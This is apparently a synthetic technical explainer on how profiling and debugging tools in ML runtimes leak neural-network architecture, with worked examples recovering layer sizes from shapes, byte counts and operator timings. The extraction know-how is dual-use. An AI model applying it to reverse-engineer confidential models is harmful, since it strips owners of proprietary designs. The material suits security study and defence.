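# How profiling interfaces in machine-learning runtimes leak model architecture

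## Layers, operators, kernels and what a side channel is

A profiling interface is any tool, file, system call or network endpoint through which a runtime, driver or chip reports how a program executed. In machine learning the program is usually a neural network, and the report typically lists the operations that ran, their order and the time each one took. Engineers use the report to find slow steps, but it can also reveal the network's architecture, meaning the types, sizes, order and connections of its layers, to people the owner meant to hide it from. Some interfaces also let the caller change or stop execution.

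A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. Most of the computation is multiplying these arrays by matrices of weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Running a trained network on new inputs is called inference, and the software that loads and runs the network is called the runtime. Examples of runtimes include ONNX Runtime and TensorFlow Serving.

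### Architecture and weights

The transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models, is a convenient example. A small one might read 128 tokens (word fragments) at a time and represent each token as a list of 512 numbers. In its attention part, three matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value. The block compares each query with each key, uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix. The feed-forward part then expands each list from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the list back to 512. After each part, the block adds the part's input to its output and normalises (rescales) the sum.

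All of that is architecture, and it fits in a paragraph. The same block's weights are about 3.1 million numbers, in four matrices of 512 by 512 and two of 512 by 2,048.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) lists what an architecture includes: the number of layers, the type of each, the connections between them (including shortcuts that skip layers), the size settings within each layer, and the activation function (the non-linear step). It calls these hyper-parameters, a word other authors reserve for training settings such as the learning rate.

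A company may publish neither the architecture nor the weights of its model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that cloud providers who train large models on proprietary data would like to keep both confidential. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the model. Yan and colleagues point out that the architecture largely determines accuracy and speed, and that finding a good one means training many candidates on the same data. This reason for secrecy is weaker when the developer fine-tuned a public model, because the design is already public and only the developer's choice of it is secret.

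### From layer to kernel

In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building networks, a developer can write the example block in a few lines because the framework supplies the attention step as a single function. Guessous's *(Beta) Implementing High-Performance Transformers with Scaled Dot Product Attention (SDPA)* describes that function and its use inside PyTorch's ready-made transformer layers. According to PyTorch's documentation, the function computes softmax(QKᵀ/√E + B)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, E is the length of one query, and B is an optional term that can mask out positions. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

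A graphics processor (GPU) cannot execute that line directly, so the framework first breaks it into operators, which are named steps of computation such as matrix multiplication or addition. Each operator then launches one or more kernels, functions that run in parallel on many threads of the GPU. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) traces this process for one multiplication. The Python call becomes a general operator, then a more specific one for two-dimensional matrices, which makes a launch call to CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for its GPUs. When a batch dimension was added to the same matrices, the same Python call ended in a different operator. NVIDIA's matrix library also has hundreds of kernel variants and chooses among them based on the shape of the matrices and the capacity of the hardware. The operators and kernels that run therefore give some information about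 the layer's dimensions, even without timing measurements.

In the execution described so far, the framework runs each operator as Python reaches it. A compiler can improve on this because it processes the whole sequence together. *PyGraph* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes how PyTorch's own compiler works. TorchDynamo captures the operators of a function as a graph. TorchInductor then rewrites the graph into more primitive operations and merges some of them. For each remaining operation, it either generates a new kernel with Triton, a language and compiler for GPU code, or calls an existing kernel from a vendor library. The result is a fixed sequence of kernel calls.

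This merging is called operator fusion. Without it, every operation adds the overhead of a kernel launch and writes its intermediate result to memory, from which the next operation must read it back (PyTorch, 2026). According to *Insum* (2025), TorchInductor can fuse many element-by-element operations and reductions (operations that collapse many numbers into one, such as a sum) into one kernel, but it uses a separate hand-written template for matrix multiplication. The following idealised count applies that rule to the example block. It leaves out bias terms and reshaping and assumes one kernel per operator before compilation.

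| Step of the block | Operators | Kernels, uncompiled | Kernels, compiled | Kernels, compiled with fused attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores, scaling, softmax, weighted average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth attention matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition and normalisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward part | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Addition and normalisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
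| Total | 15 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The last column reflects the fused attention implementations that PyTorch can select, which compute the whole formula in one kernel. The same architecture can therefore leave ten or fifteen entries in a record of kernels, depending on settings unrelated to its design. The eight matrix multiplications, which use nearly all the weights and account for most of the arithmetic, mostly still appear as separate entries.

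The word "fusion" can mislead. When Hugging Face compiled a multiplication followed by an addition, the compiler replaced the two operators in its graph with a single combined one, but the multiplication still ran on the same library kernel as before. Someone who read the operator list but not the kernel list would have wrongly concluded that the compiler had built something new.

### Where a profiler can attach

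A profiler can record at several points along this path. At the top it can log whole layers or functions, though in PyTorch only those that the developer or the framework has labelled. Below that it logs operators, then the calls that launch kernels, then the kernels as they run on the GPU. PyTorch's built-in profiler covers all of these. PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* (2023) refers the reader to other tools for looking inside a kernel, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, AMD's Omnitrace and Intel's VTune. Such tools can use performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as memory reads. A profiler shows the compiler's graph only indirectly, through the operators and kernels that replace the originals, because the graph is not itself an event in time.

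Lower-level records describe a model less in terms of its layers. By default, TorchInductor gives the Triton kernels it generates a generic name. PyTorch's documentation describes an optional debugging setting that puts the original operator into the name, so the kernel list shows what each fused kernel does.

Ghosh and colleagues report that each kernel launch takes 5 to 10 microseconds, and a single application may launch hundreds or thousands of kernels. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, avoid much of this overhead by capturing a series of launches once and replaying it as a unit. A tool that logged only launch calls on the CPU would then record one entry instead of many, although the GPU still executes every kernel.

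Profilers also differ in whether they record execution order. A trace lists operators or kernels with their start times and durations. An aggregate profile gives only summary statistics for each kernel (number of calls and total, average, minimum and maximum time), without the order in which the kernels ran.

### Disclosure, side channels and control

An interface can expose a secret architecture through direct disclosure or through a side channel. In direct disclosure, the interface's output includes the architecture. With a side channel, someone infers the architecture from effects of the computation that were not meant to reveal it, such as timing. An interface can also endanger the service by giving someone control, which is the power to change, slow or stop the execution.

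A log that prints tensor shapes directly discloses part of a model's architecture. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is the list of its dimensions. If a line records the multiplication of a 128-by-512 array by a 512-by-2,048 array, the reader can see the width of the example block (512) and the size of its feed-forward part (2,048) without any statistical analysis. The line does not include the values of the roughly one million weights in the second array.

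In the example, the first feed-forward multiplication takes about 134 million multiply-and-add steps, and the one that produces the queries takes about 34 million. If the log contains only durations, an observer who knows the hardware may infer this ratio of four from the times, and from the ratio the expansion from 512 to 2,048. The inference can be wrong. On an A100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, Hugging Face timed the same kernel on the same 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and found that it usually took about 580 microseconds, but the average over five runs was 1,084 microseconds. With 64-by-64 matrices, the GPU worked for 23 microseconds and the CPU for 2.3 milliseconds, so CPU times alone would mostly have reflected the time spent preparing and launching the work.

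Whether such a log counts as a side channel depends on the definition. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* includes an older, cryptographic sense, leakage from a physical cryptosystem, which fits a software log badly. The newer wording in NIST's entry *side channel*, taken from the 2025 taxonomy, fits well because it covers inference from a program's non-functional characteristics, such as execution time. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) treats side-channel leaks as unintentional, whereas a profiler is built to report timings. The profiler is still a side channel for layer widths, because it was not designed to reveal them.

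Real profiles often combine direct disclosure with side-channel leakage. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) identifies networks from aggregate GPU profiles and calls the profile a side channel. However, its profiles include kernel names, and a name such as `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn` directly identifies a matrix multiplication. The numbers in the name describe the tile the kernel works on, not the layer, so an observer still has to infer the layer's size.

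The third case is an endpoint that pauses the server. It returns nothing about the model, so by itself it reveals no architecture, even if anyone can call it. It does harm by stopping users from getting answers. A caller who could pause and resume the server at chosen moments might get cleaner timings, but would need a second interface to read them. An endpoint that lets a caller start a recording and then download it both gives the caller control and discloses information, and a defender has to assess the two separately.

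Researchers have also recovered network details without any profiling interface. Yan and colleagues timed accesses to a processor cache that the attacker and victim shared. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) used side-channel measurements on microcontrollers, and other work measures power draw or electromagnetic emissions. These attackers take their own measurements, so restricting a profiler does not stop them.

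### Who the observer is

The owner of the phone, camera or workstation that runs the model has the strongest position, because they can usually install any profiler and grant it full rights. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes an attacker who has a second copy of the target device and can practice on it before measuring the target. An owner often doesn't need a profiler, because the model file is on the disk and contains the architecture. Profiling is useful when the developer has encrypted the file or compiled it into a program that is hard to reverse-engineer.

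A user of the same machine shares hardware with the model but does not administer it. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker's process can run on the same processor chip as the victim's, which they consider feasible on shared clouds that accept customers' code. Anwar and colleagues assume that the attacker has an account without administrator rights and a profiler that still works for such accounts. NVIDIA later restricted this access to administrators, but Anwar and colleagues argue that cloud platforms do not enforce the restriction uniformly. They explicitly do not claim that the access they assume is available everywhere. In their experiments they also launched the victim model themselves from an executable file, which is closer to having a program that one can run but not inspect than to observing another user's process.

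A remote client sends inputs to a server and receives outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) says that the programming interfaces of cloud services usually allow nothing else and reveal neither the model's architecture nor its parameters. The client can read a profile only if whoever runs the server has left a profiling endpoint reachable over the network.

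### The premises of the argument

The claim that profiling interfaces leak secret architectures rests on four premises:

1. The record contains structure: it names operations, or gives their shapes, order or number.
2. Timings fix what the record omits, above all the sizes of layers.
3. An outsider can reach the record.
4. The architecture is worth having.

The second premise matters only where the first falls short. Timing is unnecessary when a log has complete shapes, but it is the only evidence in a bare list of durations. The third premise is easy to accept for the owner of a device but must be shown case by case for the other two observers. It also tends to conflict with the fourth, because the people who can most easily obtain a profile can often read the architecture from the model file. The case for concern is strongest when an observer can obtain the profile but cannot read the model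 file. This argument does not cover the pausing endpoint, because a stranger who can reach it can do damage whether or not the architecture is secret.

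## What profiling and debugging tools record about a model

How much of a network's structure is recorded depends on the tool, and even more on its settings. The same program can produce just a list of durations or a file with the dimensions of every layer. Developers mostly run the tools described here on their own machines.

PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, which runs models stored in the ONNX exchange format, both write traces that Chrome's trace viewer can open, using a structured text format called JSON. Each event has a name, a start time, a duration, and the IDs of the process and thread that ran it. ONNX Runtime's source code sorts events into four categories: session, node, kernel and API. Session events cover loading the model and complete runs, node events cover single operators, and kernel events cover work on the GPU. Many events also have extra fields, which contain most of the information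 about the architecture.

### What each field discloses

An operator's name shows what type of layer, or part of a layer, it implements. ONNX Runtime's *Profiling Tools* gives an example in which an addition named `Add_1234` takes 17 microseconds on the host and launches a GPU kernel, `ort_add_cuda_kernel`, which runs for 33 microseconds. But *Profiling onnxruntime* notes that the profile omits the operator's domain (the namespace it comes from), so different operators with the same name look alike.

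AMD's *Performance report column reference* recommends studying operators rather than kernel names, because a name that begins with `Cijk_Ailk_Bljk_BBS` gives almost no idea of the computation. The same kernel name can also stand for different computations, depending on shape, data type and memory layout.

Start times give the order of events, which PyTorch's exported trace preserves but its summary table does not. In a network that runs one layer after another, this order also shows how the layers connect. In a network with shortcuts, an addition of two equally sized arrays suggests that a branch has rejoined the main path, but a list of events does not show where the branch began.

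Shapes reveal the most about a model. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a convolution has two input shapes, 5×64×56×56 and 64×64×3×3. A convolution slides small filters across an image and produces one output channel per filter. The first shape describes five images of 56 by 56 pixels with 64 channels each, and the second describes 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels and 64 channels deep. These shapes don't show the stride (how far the filter moves at each step) or the padding (the border around the image). A change to PyTorch's profiler, *When record_inputs=True, record scalar lists of length <= 30*, added these settings to the record.

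*Add type and shape information to profiled numbers* (RandySheriffH, 2022) added the type and shape of every node's inputs and outputs to ONNX Runtime's profiling output. *Enable shape-sensitive analysis in ProfileExplorer for GPU kernels* (Udupa) later used such data to rank GPU kernels by shape, so an engineer can see which dimensions correspond to a given kernel event.

Byte counts can be enough without any shapes. *Profiling of ONNX graph with onnxruntime* prints a trace of a nearest-neighbour regressor, which predicts from similar stored examples. It is not a neural network, but its distance calculation relates the same three dimensions as a matrix multiplication. The event for that step lists 800 bytes of input, 80,000 bytes of stored parameters and 80,000 bytes of output. Suppose the step compares b inputs with n stored rows, and each has d features. The three arrays then hold bd,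 nd and bn numbers, so:

d² = (bd × nd) / bn

If each number takes eight bytes, the arrays hold 100, 10,000 and 10,000 numbers, which gives d = 10, b = 10 and n = 1,000. These values match the code that built the model. Four-byte numbers would make d the square root of 200, which is not a whole number. Two-byte numbers would give d = 20, b = 20 and n = 2,000, which is also a possible model, so the reader needs to know the data type.

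The data type also shows the network's numerical precision, which matters to someone who wants to copy its speed. The device field shows where an operator ran. ONNX Runtime names the execution provider, its component for a particular kind of hardware. Ascend's *Timeline and Summary Data*, which documents the profiler for Huawei's AI processors, lists the type of core instead. This field reveals little about architecture by itself, but it shows where a runtime handed part of the network to an accelerator.

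Source information can identify a model without any inference. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.profiler.profiler* describes an option that records the file and line number behind each operator. A path that ends in the source file of a public model family would name the family. Another option records the hierarchy of modules (the named building blocks in the developer's code), but only for models in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for compiled programs. For jobs that run across several processes, PyTorch also records the number of processes and the communication software. Its standard routine for saving traces puts the machine's name in the file name by default.

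Debuggers can also save the tensors. Apache TVM's *Debugger* describes how the debug executor of TVM, a neural network compiler, writes tensors to disk in a binary format that a loading function can read. Such a dump may contain users' data, and it can expose weights indirectly. If a layer multiplies inputs X by weights W to produce Y, anyone who has X and Y can solve Y = XW for W, provided X has as many linearly independent rows as W has rows. For a layer that reads 512 numbers per token and processes 128 tokens per run, four runs could provide enough rows, ignoring bias terms and rounding.

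### Rebuilding a small network from a published trace

The output of the introductory example in ONNX Runtime's *Profile the execution of a simple model* lists only loading and initialisation, with no operators, because the code turns profiling on for one session and then runs a different one. Apache TVM's sample output is more useful because it has nine operator events. The table lists them in order, with shortened names, rounded times and an interpretation in the last column.

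| Event | Time (ms) | Printed shape | What the shape appears to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout change | 0.06 | 1×1×224×224 | Input image |
| Convolution | 12.44 | 1×1×224×224×1 | Input after the layout change |
| Bias addition, ReLU | 4.38 | 8×1×5×5×1×8 | Weights of the first convolution |
| Convolution | 213.11 | 1×8×224×224×8 | Output of the first convolution |
| Bias addition, ReLU | 2.27 | 64×1×1 | Biases of the first convolution |
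| Convolution | 104.62 | 1×8×224×224×8 | Output of the first ReLU |
| Bias addition, ReLU | 2.00 | 8×8×3×3×8×8 | Weights of the second convolution |
| Convolution | 25.22 | 1×8×224×224×8 | Output of the second convolution |
| Bias addition, reshaping | 1.55 | 64×1×1 | Biases of the second convolution |

The function names reveal the network's basic structure. It has four convolutions in sequence, and a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each of the first three. TVM fused each bias addition and ReLU into one function, but the function's name still includes both. After the fourth convolution, the names list a reshape, a transpose and another reshape. Networks that enlarge images often use this pattern to turn groups of channels into blocks of pixels.

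The shapes appear to be a list of every array in the graph, including weights and biases, that TVM printed down the column one per row. All nine shapes fit this reading, but they do not all match the events in their rows. The third event, for example, adds biases and applies a ReLU to an image, which cannot produce the six-dimensional array with a 5-by-5 core listed beside it.

TVM also splits channels into blocks, here of eight. The weight array 8×1×5×5×1×8 means 8 × 8 = 64 output channels, one input channel and 5-by-5 filters. The array 8×8×3×3×8×8 means 64 output channels, 64 input channels and 3-by-3 filters. So the first layer takes a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 1,600 weights, while the second has 36,864. Both layers keep the image at its original size. The dimensions so far come directly from the trace, and the durations have not been needed.

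The list of arrays is longer than the list of events, so the column ends before it reaches the last two convolutions. Their sizes have to be inferred from the times. At a fixed image size, the arithmetic in a convolution grows with the number of input channels, the number of output channels and the area of the filter. The third convolution took 0.49 times as long as the second. If it also uses 3-by-3 filters on 64 channels, that ratio implies about 31 output channels, and 32 is the natural guess. The next event's full name, `relu2_NCHW2c`, is consistent with 32, because `2c` indicates blocks of two channels and so an even number of channels.

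The fourth convolution's dimensions are less certain. It took 0.118 times as long as the second, which would mean about 15 output channels if it applies 3-by-3 filters to 32 inputs. If the final reshaping enlarges a single-channel image equally in both directions, the number of channels must be a square, and the closest is 16. However, the first convolution took about a third longer than predicted from the second's time. If the fourth did too, the estimate would fall to about 11, between 9 and 16. The trace therefore gives the type and order of every layer, the exact dimensions of two convolutions and a good guess at the third's, but doesn't settle whether the fourth has 9 or 16 output channels.

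### What missing fields conceal

PyTorch's profiler records tensor shapes only if the developer asks for them. According to its documentation, recording them adds overhead, makes the profiler hold on to tensors temporarily and may prevent some optimisations. Shapes are also optional in on-demand traces, and PyTorch's *make input shape collection opt-in for on-demand tracing* gives file size as the reason. Even with the option on, some Triton kernels in vLLM, a server for language models, lack shapes, although PyTorch's own operators have them, according to AMD's *Tensor shape metadata in PyTorch profiler traces in TraceLens*. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, omits them until the user sets an option.

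The compiler onnx-mlir can build a model so that it logs the time of each operator, with or without array shapes. A report on the language model granite-3.1-2b lists 81 transposes, operations that swap the dimensions of an array. A reader can infer little from the count alone, but with shapes, the report separates 40 transposes of a 1×256×32×64 array from 40 of a 1×256×8×64 array and one of a third kind.

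Someone who knows transformers can read most of an attention design from those two lines. The model processed 256 tokens. It has 32 query heads (parallel attention calculations) of 64 numbers each, for a total query width of 2,048. It has 8 heads for keys or values, so several query heads share each of them. The repetition suggests that the model has 40 blocks, assuming each block performs each transpose once.

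Operation counts still narrow down the possible architectures when shape recording is off. Another onnx-mlir report, without shapes, lists 72 matrix multiplications. These could come from nine transformer blocks with eight multiplications each or twelve blocks with six, and the report doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

Layers without names are easier to identify if their shapes are recorded. For example, a 64×64×3×3 array recorded alongside a batch of images is almost certainly the filters of a convolution. If both names and shapes are missing, a reader has to match the order and duration of anonymous events to known kinds of layer.

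ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and embedded devices, stores a model's structure and its timings in separate files. Arm explains that a developer creates an ETRecord when exporting the model. The ETRecord contains the graph, the operator names and the handles that link events to the graph. When the device runs the model with event tracing on, it writes an ETDump, which contains the timings. A person who obtains only the ETDump does not have the handles that link those timings to the graph. In Arm's example, a profile of the language model GPT-2 has 1,179 execution events, and combining the two files shows that a repeated multiply-and-add operator takes most of the time. Arm warns that pairing an ETDump with the ETRecord of a different export can attach timings to the wrong nodes.

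Profilers sometimes record several operators as one event. *Profiling onnxruntime execution* builds a network from a matrix multiplication, an addition and a ReLU, and ONNX Runtime reports one event called `fused /MatMulAddFusion`. The name identifies the multiplication and the addition, but not the ReLU.

An accelerator that runs a large part of the network hides much more. In Arm's examples for XNNPACK, a library of fast CPU routines, and Ethos-U, a family of small AI processors, events inside the delegated part lack the information needed to link them to the graph. ExecuTorch's Inspector tool can still report aggregate times for the delegate. For Qualcomm's accelerators, ONNX Runtime offers basic and detailed profiling, and the detailed level logs individual operators but slows execution somewhat. If a runtime hands over the whole network and reports only one event, an observer learns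 the total time and perhaps the shapes of the input and output, but little about the layers in between.

### How recording starts and where the output goes

For most of these tools to work, the developer must switch on profiling in the code (PyTorch and ONNX Runtime), build with a profiling flag (TVM), or compile the model with instrumentation (onnx-mlir). Two exceptions matter for a program already deployed.

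ONNX Runtime's *Logging & Tracing* describes event providers for Event Tracing for Windows, the operating system's recording service. A user or developer can switch them on while the program runs, including on production systems. Since version 1.17, someone who starts such a trace can also make ONNX Runtime's log messages more detailed, and the log includes session options. The profiling events are available through the same service.

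The other exception is AWS Neuron, the software for Amazon's AI chips. Its *Capture and View Profiles in Neuron Explorer* recommends environment variables (settings outside the program) when the code is hard to change, as in a finished container image. Anyone who controls the container's settings can then start a recording. The first variable turns on system-level events, and a second adds the detailed device profile. For jobs on several machines, the instructions call for an output folder on a volume that all workers share, so anyone else with access to that volume may be able to read the files.

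A device profile from AWS Neuron consists of two files, the trace and the compiled model that produced it. Engineers need the compiled model to interpret the trace. The profile records individual instructions, including the operation code and operands for each. Setting extra variables before compilation adds more descriptive layer names and source locations.

TVM's debugger also writes the optimised graph as JSON. The file gives each node's type, name, function and inputs, along with the shape and data type of every entry in the graph. This resolves the ambiguity over the fourth convolution and any doubt about shortcuts. The documentation describes the executor for graphs from Relay, an older part of TVM.

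| Tool | Fields for each event | Structure it includes | Default | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | Operator, start, duration, provider, byte sizes | Types and shapes since 2022 | Off until a session option or Windows tracing starts it | JSON file, or the Windows tracing service |
| PyTorch | Operator, kernel, start, duration | Shapes, source lines and modules on request | Shapes and source lines off | Summary table, or JSON file on export |
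| Apache TVM | Fused operator, start, duration | Shapes, complete graph, tensors | Needs a profiling build and the debug executor | Temporary or chosen folder |
| ExecuTorch | Durations in the ETDump | Graph and operator names in the ETRecord | Needs event tracing | Two separate files |
| onnx-mlir | Operator, duration | Shapes and node names on request | Needs a compile-time option | Text log |
| Ascend | Operator, type, start, duration, core | Shapes, data types and formats in the kernel table | Call stacks and shapes in the timeline on request | CSV and JSON files |
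| AWS Neuron | System events, or device instructions | Compiled model beside the trace | Off, and device profile still off after the first switch | Output folder, which workers may share |

TVM's debugger and an ETRecord disclose the most about an architecture because they contain the graph. Neuron's paired files may disclose as much, but recovering layers from a compiled program takes more work than reading a graph. ONNX Runtime's current profile, Ascend's kernel table and onnx-mlir's log, when it includes shapes, disclose the layers one at a time, so a reader mainly has to infer how they connect.

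PyTorch's default trace, onnx-mlir's plain log and an ETDump on its own omit tensor sizes. This gives little protection against someone who controls the settings, because PyTorch and onnx-mlir both have an option that adds the shapes. But an observer who finds such a trace recorded by someone else, or who can use only a restricted interface, has to estimate the sizes from the durations.

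## How operator timings reveal layer sizes

A trace without shapes still records the duration of every operator, which depends on the layer's dimensions because they determine how many multiplications the chip performs and how much data it fetches. The values of the weights usually don't affect the duration. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), which measures the time a language model saves by stopping before its last layer, used a matrix of random numbers in its timing runs because only the matrix's shape affects the elapsed time. Small microcontrollers can be an exception. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) recovered the weights themselves from timing and power measurements on such chips.

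### The timing formula

A common estimate of an operator's duration is:

t = max(F/P, B/W) + t₀

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations and P is the number the chip performs per second. B is the number of bytes moved to or from main memory, and W is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The last term, t₀, is a fixed overhead, mostly the time it takes to launch the kernel.

The formula takes the maximum because a chip can usually calculate and fetch data at the same time. With perfect overlap, the slower activity determines the run time, as Berkeley Lab explains in its training slides. JAX's *All About Rooflines* gives the sum of the two times as an upper bound, which is at most twice the maximum. B can be hard to predict because, as Argonne National Laboratory's *Tools Roofline* (2026) points out, it includes the effects of caches and so can differ greatly from the number of bytes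 the program requests.

According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, matrix multiplication is a building block of both fully connected and convolutional layers. Suppose a layer multiplies an m-by-k array by a k-by-n array. Each of the mn outputs needs k multiplications and about k additions. If every number takes s bytes and crosses the memory bus once, then:

F = 2mkn

B = s(mk + kn + mn)

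For a convolution, suppose the output image is w by h pixels, the filters are f by f, and there are c input channels and c′ output channels. Each output number needs f²c multiplications, so:

F = 2whc′f²c

B = s(input pixels × c + f²cc′ + whc′)

*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) reports that convolution time on a CPU is proportional to the same count of multiplications.

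P and W are the speeds a particular kernel achieves, which are lower than the manufacturer's peak figures. The multiplication that Hugging Face timed at 580 microseconds on an A100 involves 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, so P was about 240 trillion operations per second. A different kernel on the same chip could be slower. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) explain in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* that TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference framework, times several implementations of a layer and keeps the fastest.

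They also found that the image network MobileNetV2 ran more slowly than its predecessor on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, although its designers had measured it as faster on a phone's CPU. An observer therefore has to calibrate the formula on the same hardware and software as the target.

### A worked example

A language model generates text one token at a time, so m = 1 and nearly all the memory traffic consists of weights. Suppose each weight takes two bytes and the memory delivers 1 TB per second. A 1,024-by-1,024 attention projection then has about 1.05 million weights and moves 2.1 MB in about 2.1 microseconds. A feed-forward layer that expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096 has about 4.19 million weights and moves 8.4 MB in about 8.4 microseconds. The feed-forward layer's arithmetic would take only 0.035 microseconds at 240 trillion operations per second, so memory bandwidth determines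 the duration.

An observer who has only the two durations can reverse the calculation. The feed-forward layer's 8.4 microseconds imply about 4.19 million weights, which fits both 1,024 by 4,096 and 2,048 by 2,048 equally well. The projection's 2.1 microseconds imply about 1.05 million weights. If the observer assumes that the projection is square, each side is the square root of 1.05 million, or about 1,024. This is also the width of the model, so the feed-forward layer must accept 1,024 numbers. Dividing 4.19 million by 1,024 gives about 4,096 outputs.

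The assumption that the projection is square can be wrong. In models whose query heads share keys and values, such as granite-3.1-2b, the key and value projections are narrower than the query projection. Suppose a model has a width of 2,048 and four query heads for each key head. Its key projection is 2,048 by 512, so it also has 1.05 million weights. Its query projection is 2,048 by 2,048. Both durations therefore also fit a model twice as wide. The table compares the two models, assuming each has a feed-forward part four times as wide as the model.

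| Operator | Width 1,024, square projections (µs) | Width 2,048, narrow keys and values (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Keys | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Values | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Fourth attention matrix | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Feed-forward expansion | 8.4 | 33.6 |
| Feed-forward contraction | 8.4 | 33.6 |

An observer can immediately tell these two models apart from a trace that preserves the order of operators, but has to rely on the assumption when only two isolated durations are available.

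Kernel launch overhead can hide the projection's size. Ghosh and colleagues put this overhead at 5 to 10 microseconds per launch, which is longer than the projection takes to run. If the CPU can launch only one kernel every 5 microseconds, the GPU finishes the projection and waits. An observer who sees only the time between launches then measures 5 microseconds for the projection and for every other layer that moves less than 5 MB.

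In other cases the overhead adds to the run time. With 5 extra microseconds each, the layers take 7.1 and 13.4 microseconds, and an observer who ignored the overhead would calculate a width of about 1,880 from the shorter time. Subtracting one time from the other removes a constant overhead. The difference of 6.3 microseconds corresponds to 3.15 million weights. If the model has width d and the feed-forward part is four times as wide, those weights number 4d² − d² = 3d², so d is again 1,024.

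Subtracting the overhead doesn't remove its random variation. If the overhead varied by 2 microseconds in either direction, a single measurement of the projection would be consistent with any width from about 220 to 1,430. This variation affects GPU timestamps less than CPU timestamps because GPU timestamps exclude most of the launch overhead.

### One equation, several unknowns

An operator's duration gives an attacker one equation, but a matrix multiplication has three unknown dimensions and a convolution has more. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) describes the same difficulty in attacks based on memory traffic. Different layer structures can produce identical side-channel values, so an attacker has to narrow many candidates down to a few.

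Some common designs make it harder to infer layer sizes from timings. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56-by-56 image needs about 231 million operations, exactly as many as one with 128 input and 128 output channels on a 28-by-28 image. Many image networks, including the ResNet family, halve the image's sides and double the channels from one stage to the next, so many of their layers take almost the same time whenever arithmetic is the bottleneck.

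An observer can narrow the candidates because engineers usually choose round numbers for layer widths. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, round their width estimates to multiples of 128 for this reason. Suppose the observer in the worked example measures the feed-forward layer at 8.39 microseconds and trusts the figure to within 2%. Then 77 combinations of input and output width fit if both are multiples of 128, and nine fit if both are powers of two. If the observer also knows that the input width is 1,024, the only multiple of 128 that fits as the output width is 4,096.

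That last step works because the output of one layer is the input of the next. *CSI Neural Network* uses what it recovers from each layer to recover the next one. Errors therefore carry over. An observer who wrongly settled on an input width of 1,152 would find that 3,584 outputs also fit the time to within 2%, and would then take 3,584 as the input width of the following layer.

A second kind of measurement is a better check. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that first calculates a layer's possible dimensions from the sizes of the data blocks the layer reads and writes. The attacker then times the layer and rules out dimensions whose number of multiplications doesn't fit the run time.

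A 2% tolerance is realistic only with repeated measurements. Slow runs can distort an average, as in Hugging Face's test, so the median or the fastest run is a better choice.

### Varying the input length

An observer who can choose the inputs gets more equations from the same layer. Rewriting the formula for memory traffic as B = s(kn + m(k + n)) shows that time grows linearly with the number of tokens, m, while memory is the bottleneck. The slope gives the sum of the layer's two dimensions, and the value at m = 0 gives their product. If the sum is 5,120 and the product is 4,194,304, the dimensions must be 1,024 and 4,096. The line doesn't show which is the input dimension, because a layer that maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 gives the same line as one that maps 4,096 to 1,024.

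The effect is small, however. In the worked example, 100 extra tokens would add about 1.0 microsecond to the runtime of the 1,024-by-4,096 layer and 0.8 microseconds to that of a 2,048-by-2,048 layer. The arrays for 100 tokens are also small enough to stay in many GPUs' caches, in which case they would not count towards B and the slope would disappear.

With long inputs, attention gives a clearer signal. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model of width d, the query projection needs 2ℓd² operations, and comparing every query with every key needs 2ℓ²d, which is ℓ/d times as many. At 4,096 tokens, the comparison takes four times as long as the projection if the width is 1,024, and twice as long if it is 2,048. This assumes that both kernels reach the same speed and that the comparison kernel processes every pair of tokens. A fused attention kernel also computes the weighted average, which doubles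 its arithmetic, so the observer needs to know which implementation ran.

Real kernels don't follow these smooth formulas exactly, because a GPU divides the output of a matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles. If the output isn't a whole number of tiles, the GPU processes some that are partly empty. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* illustrates this with a matrix that needs nine blocks of threads, only four of which do a full share of the work. With tiles 128 columns wide, outputs of 1,025 and 1,152 columns need the same number of tiles.

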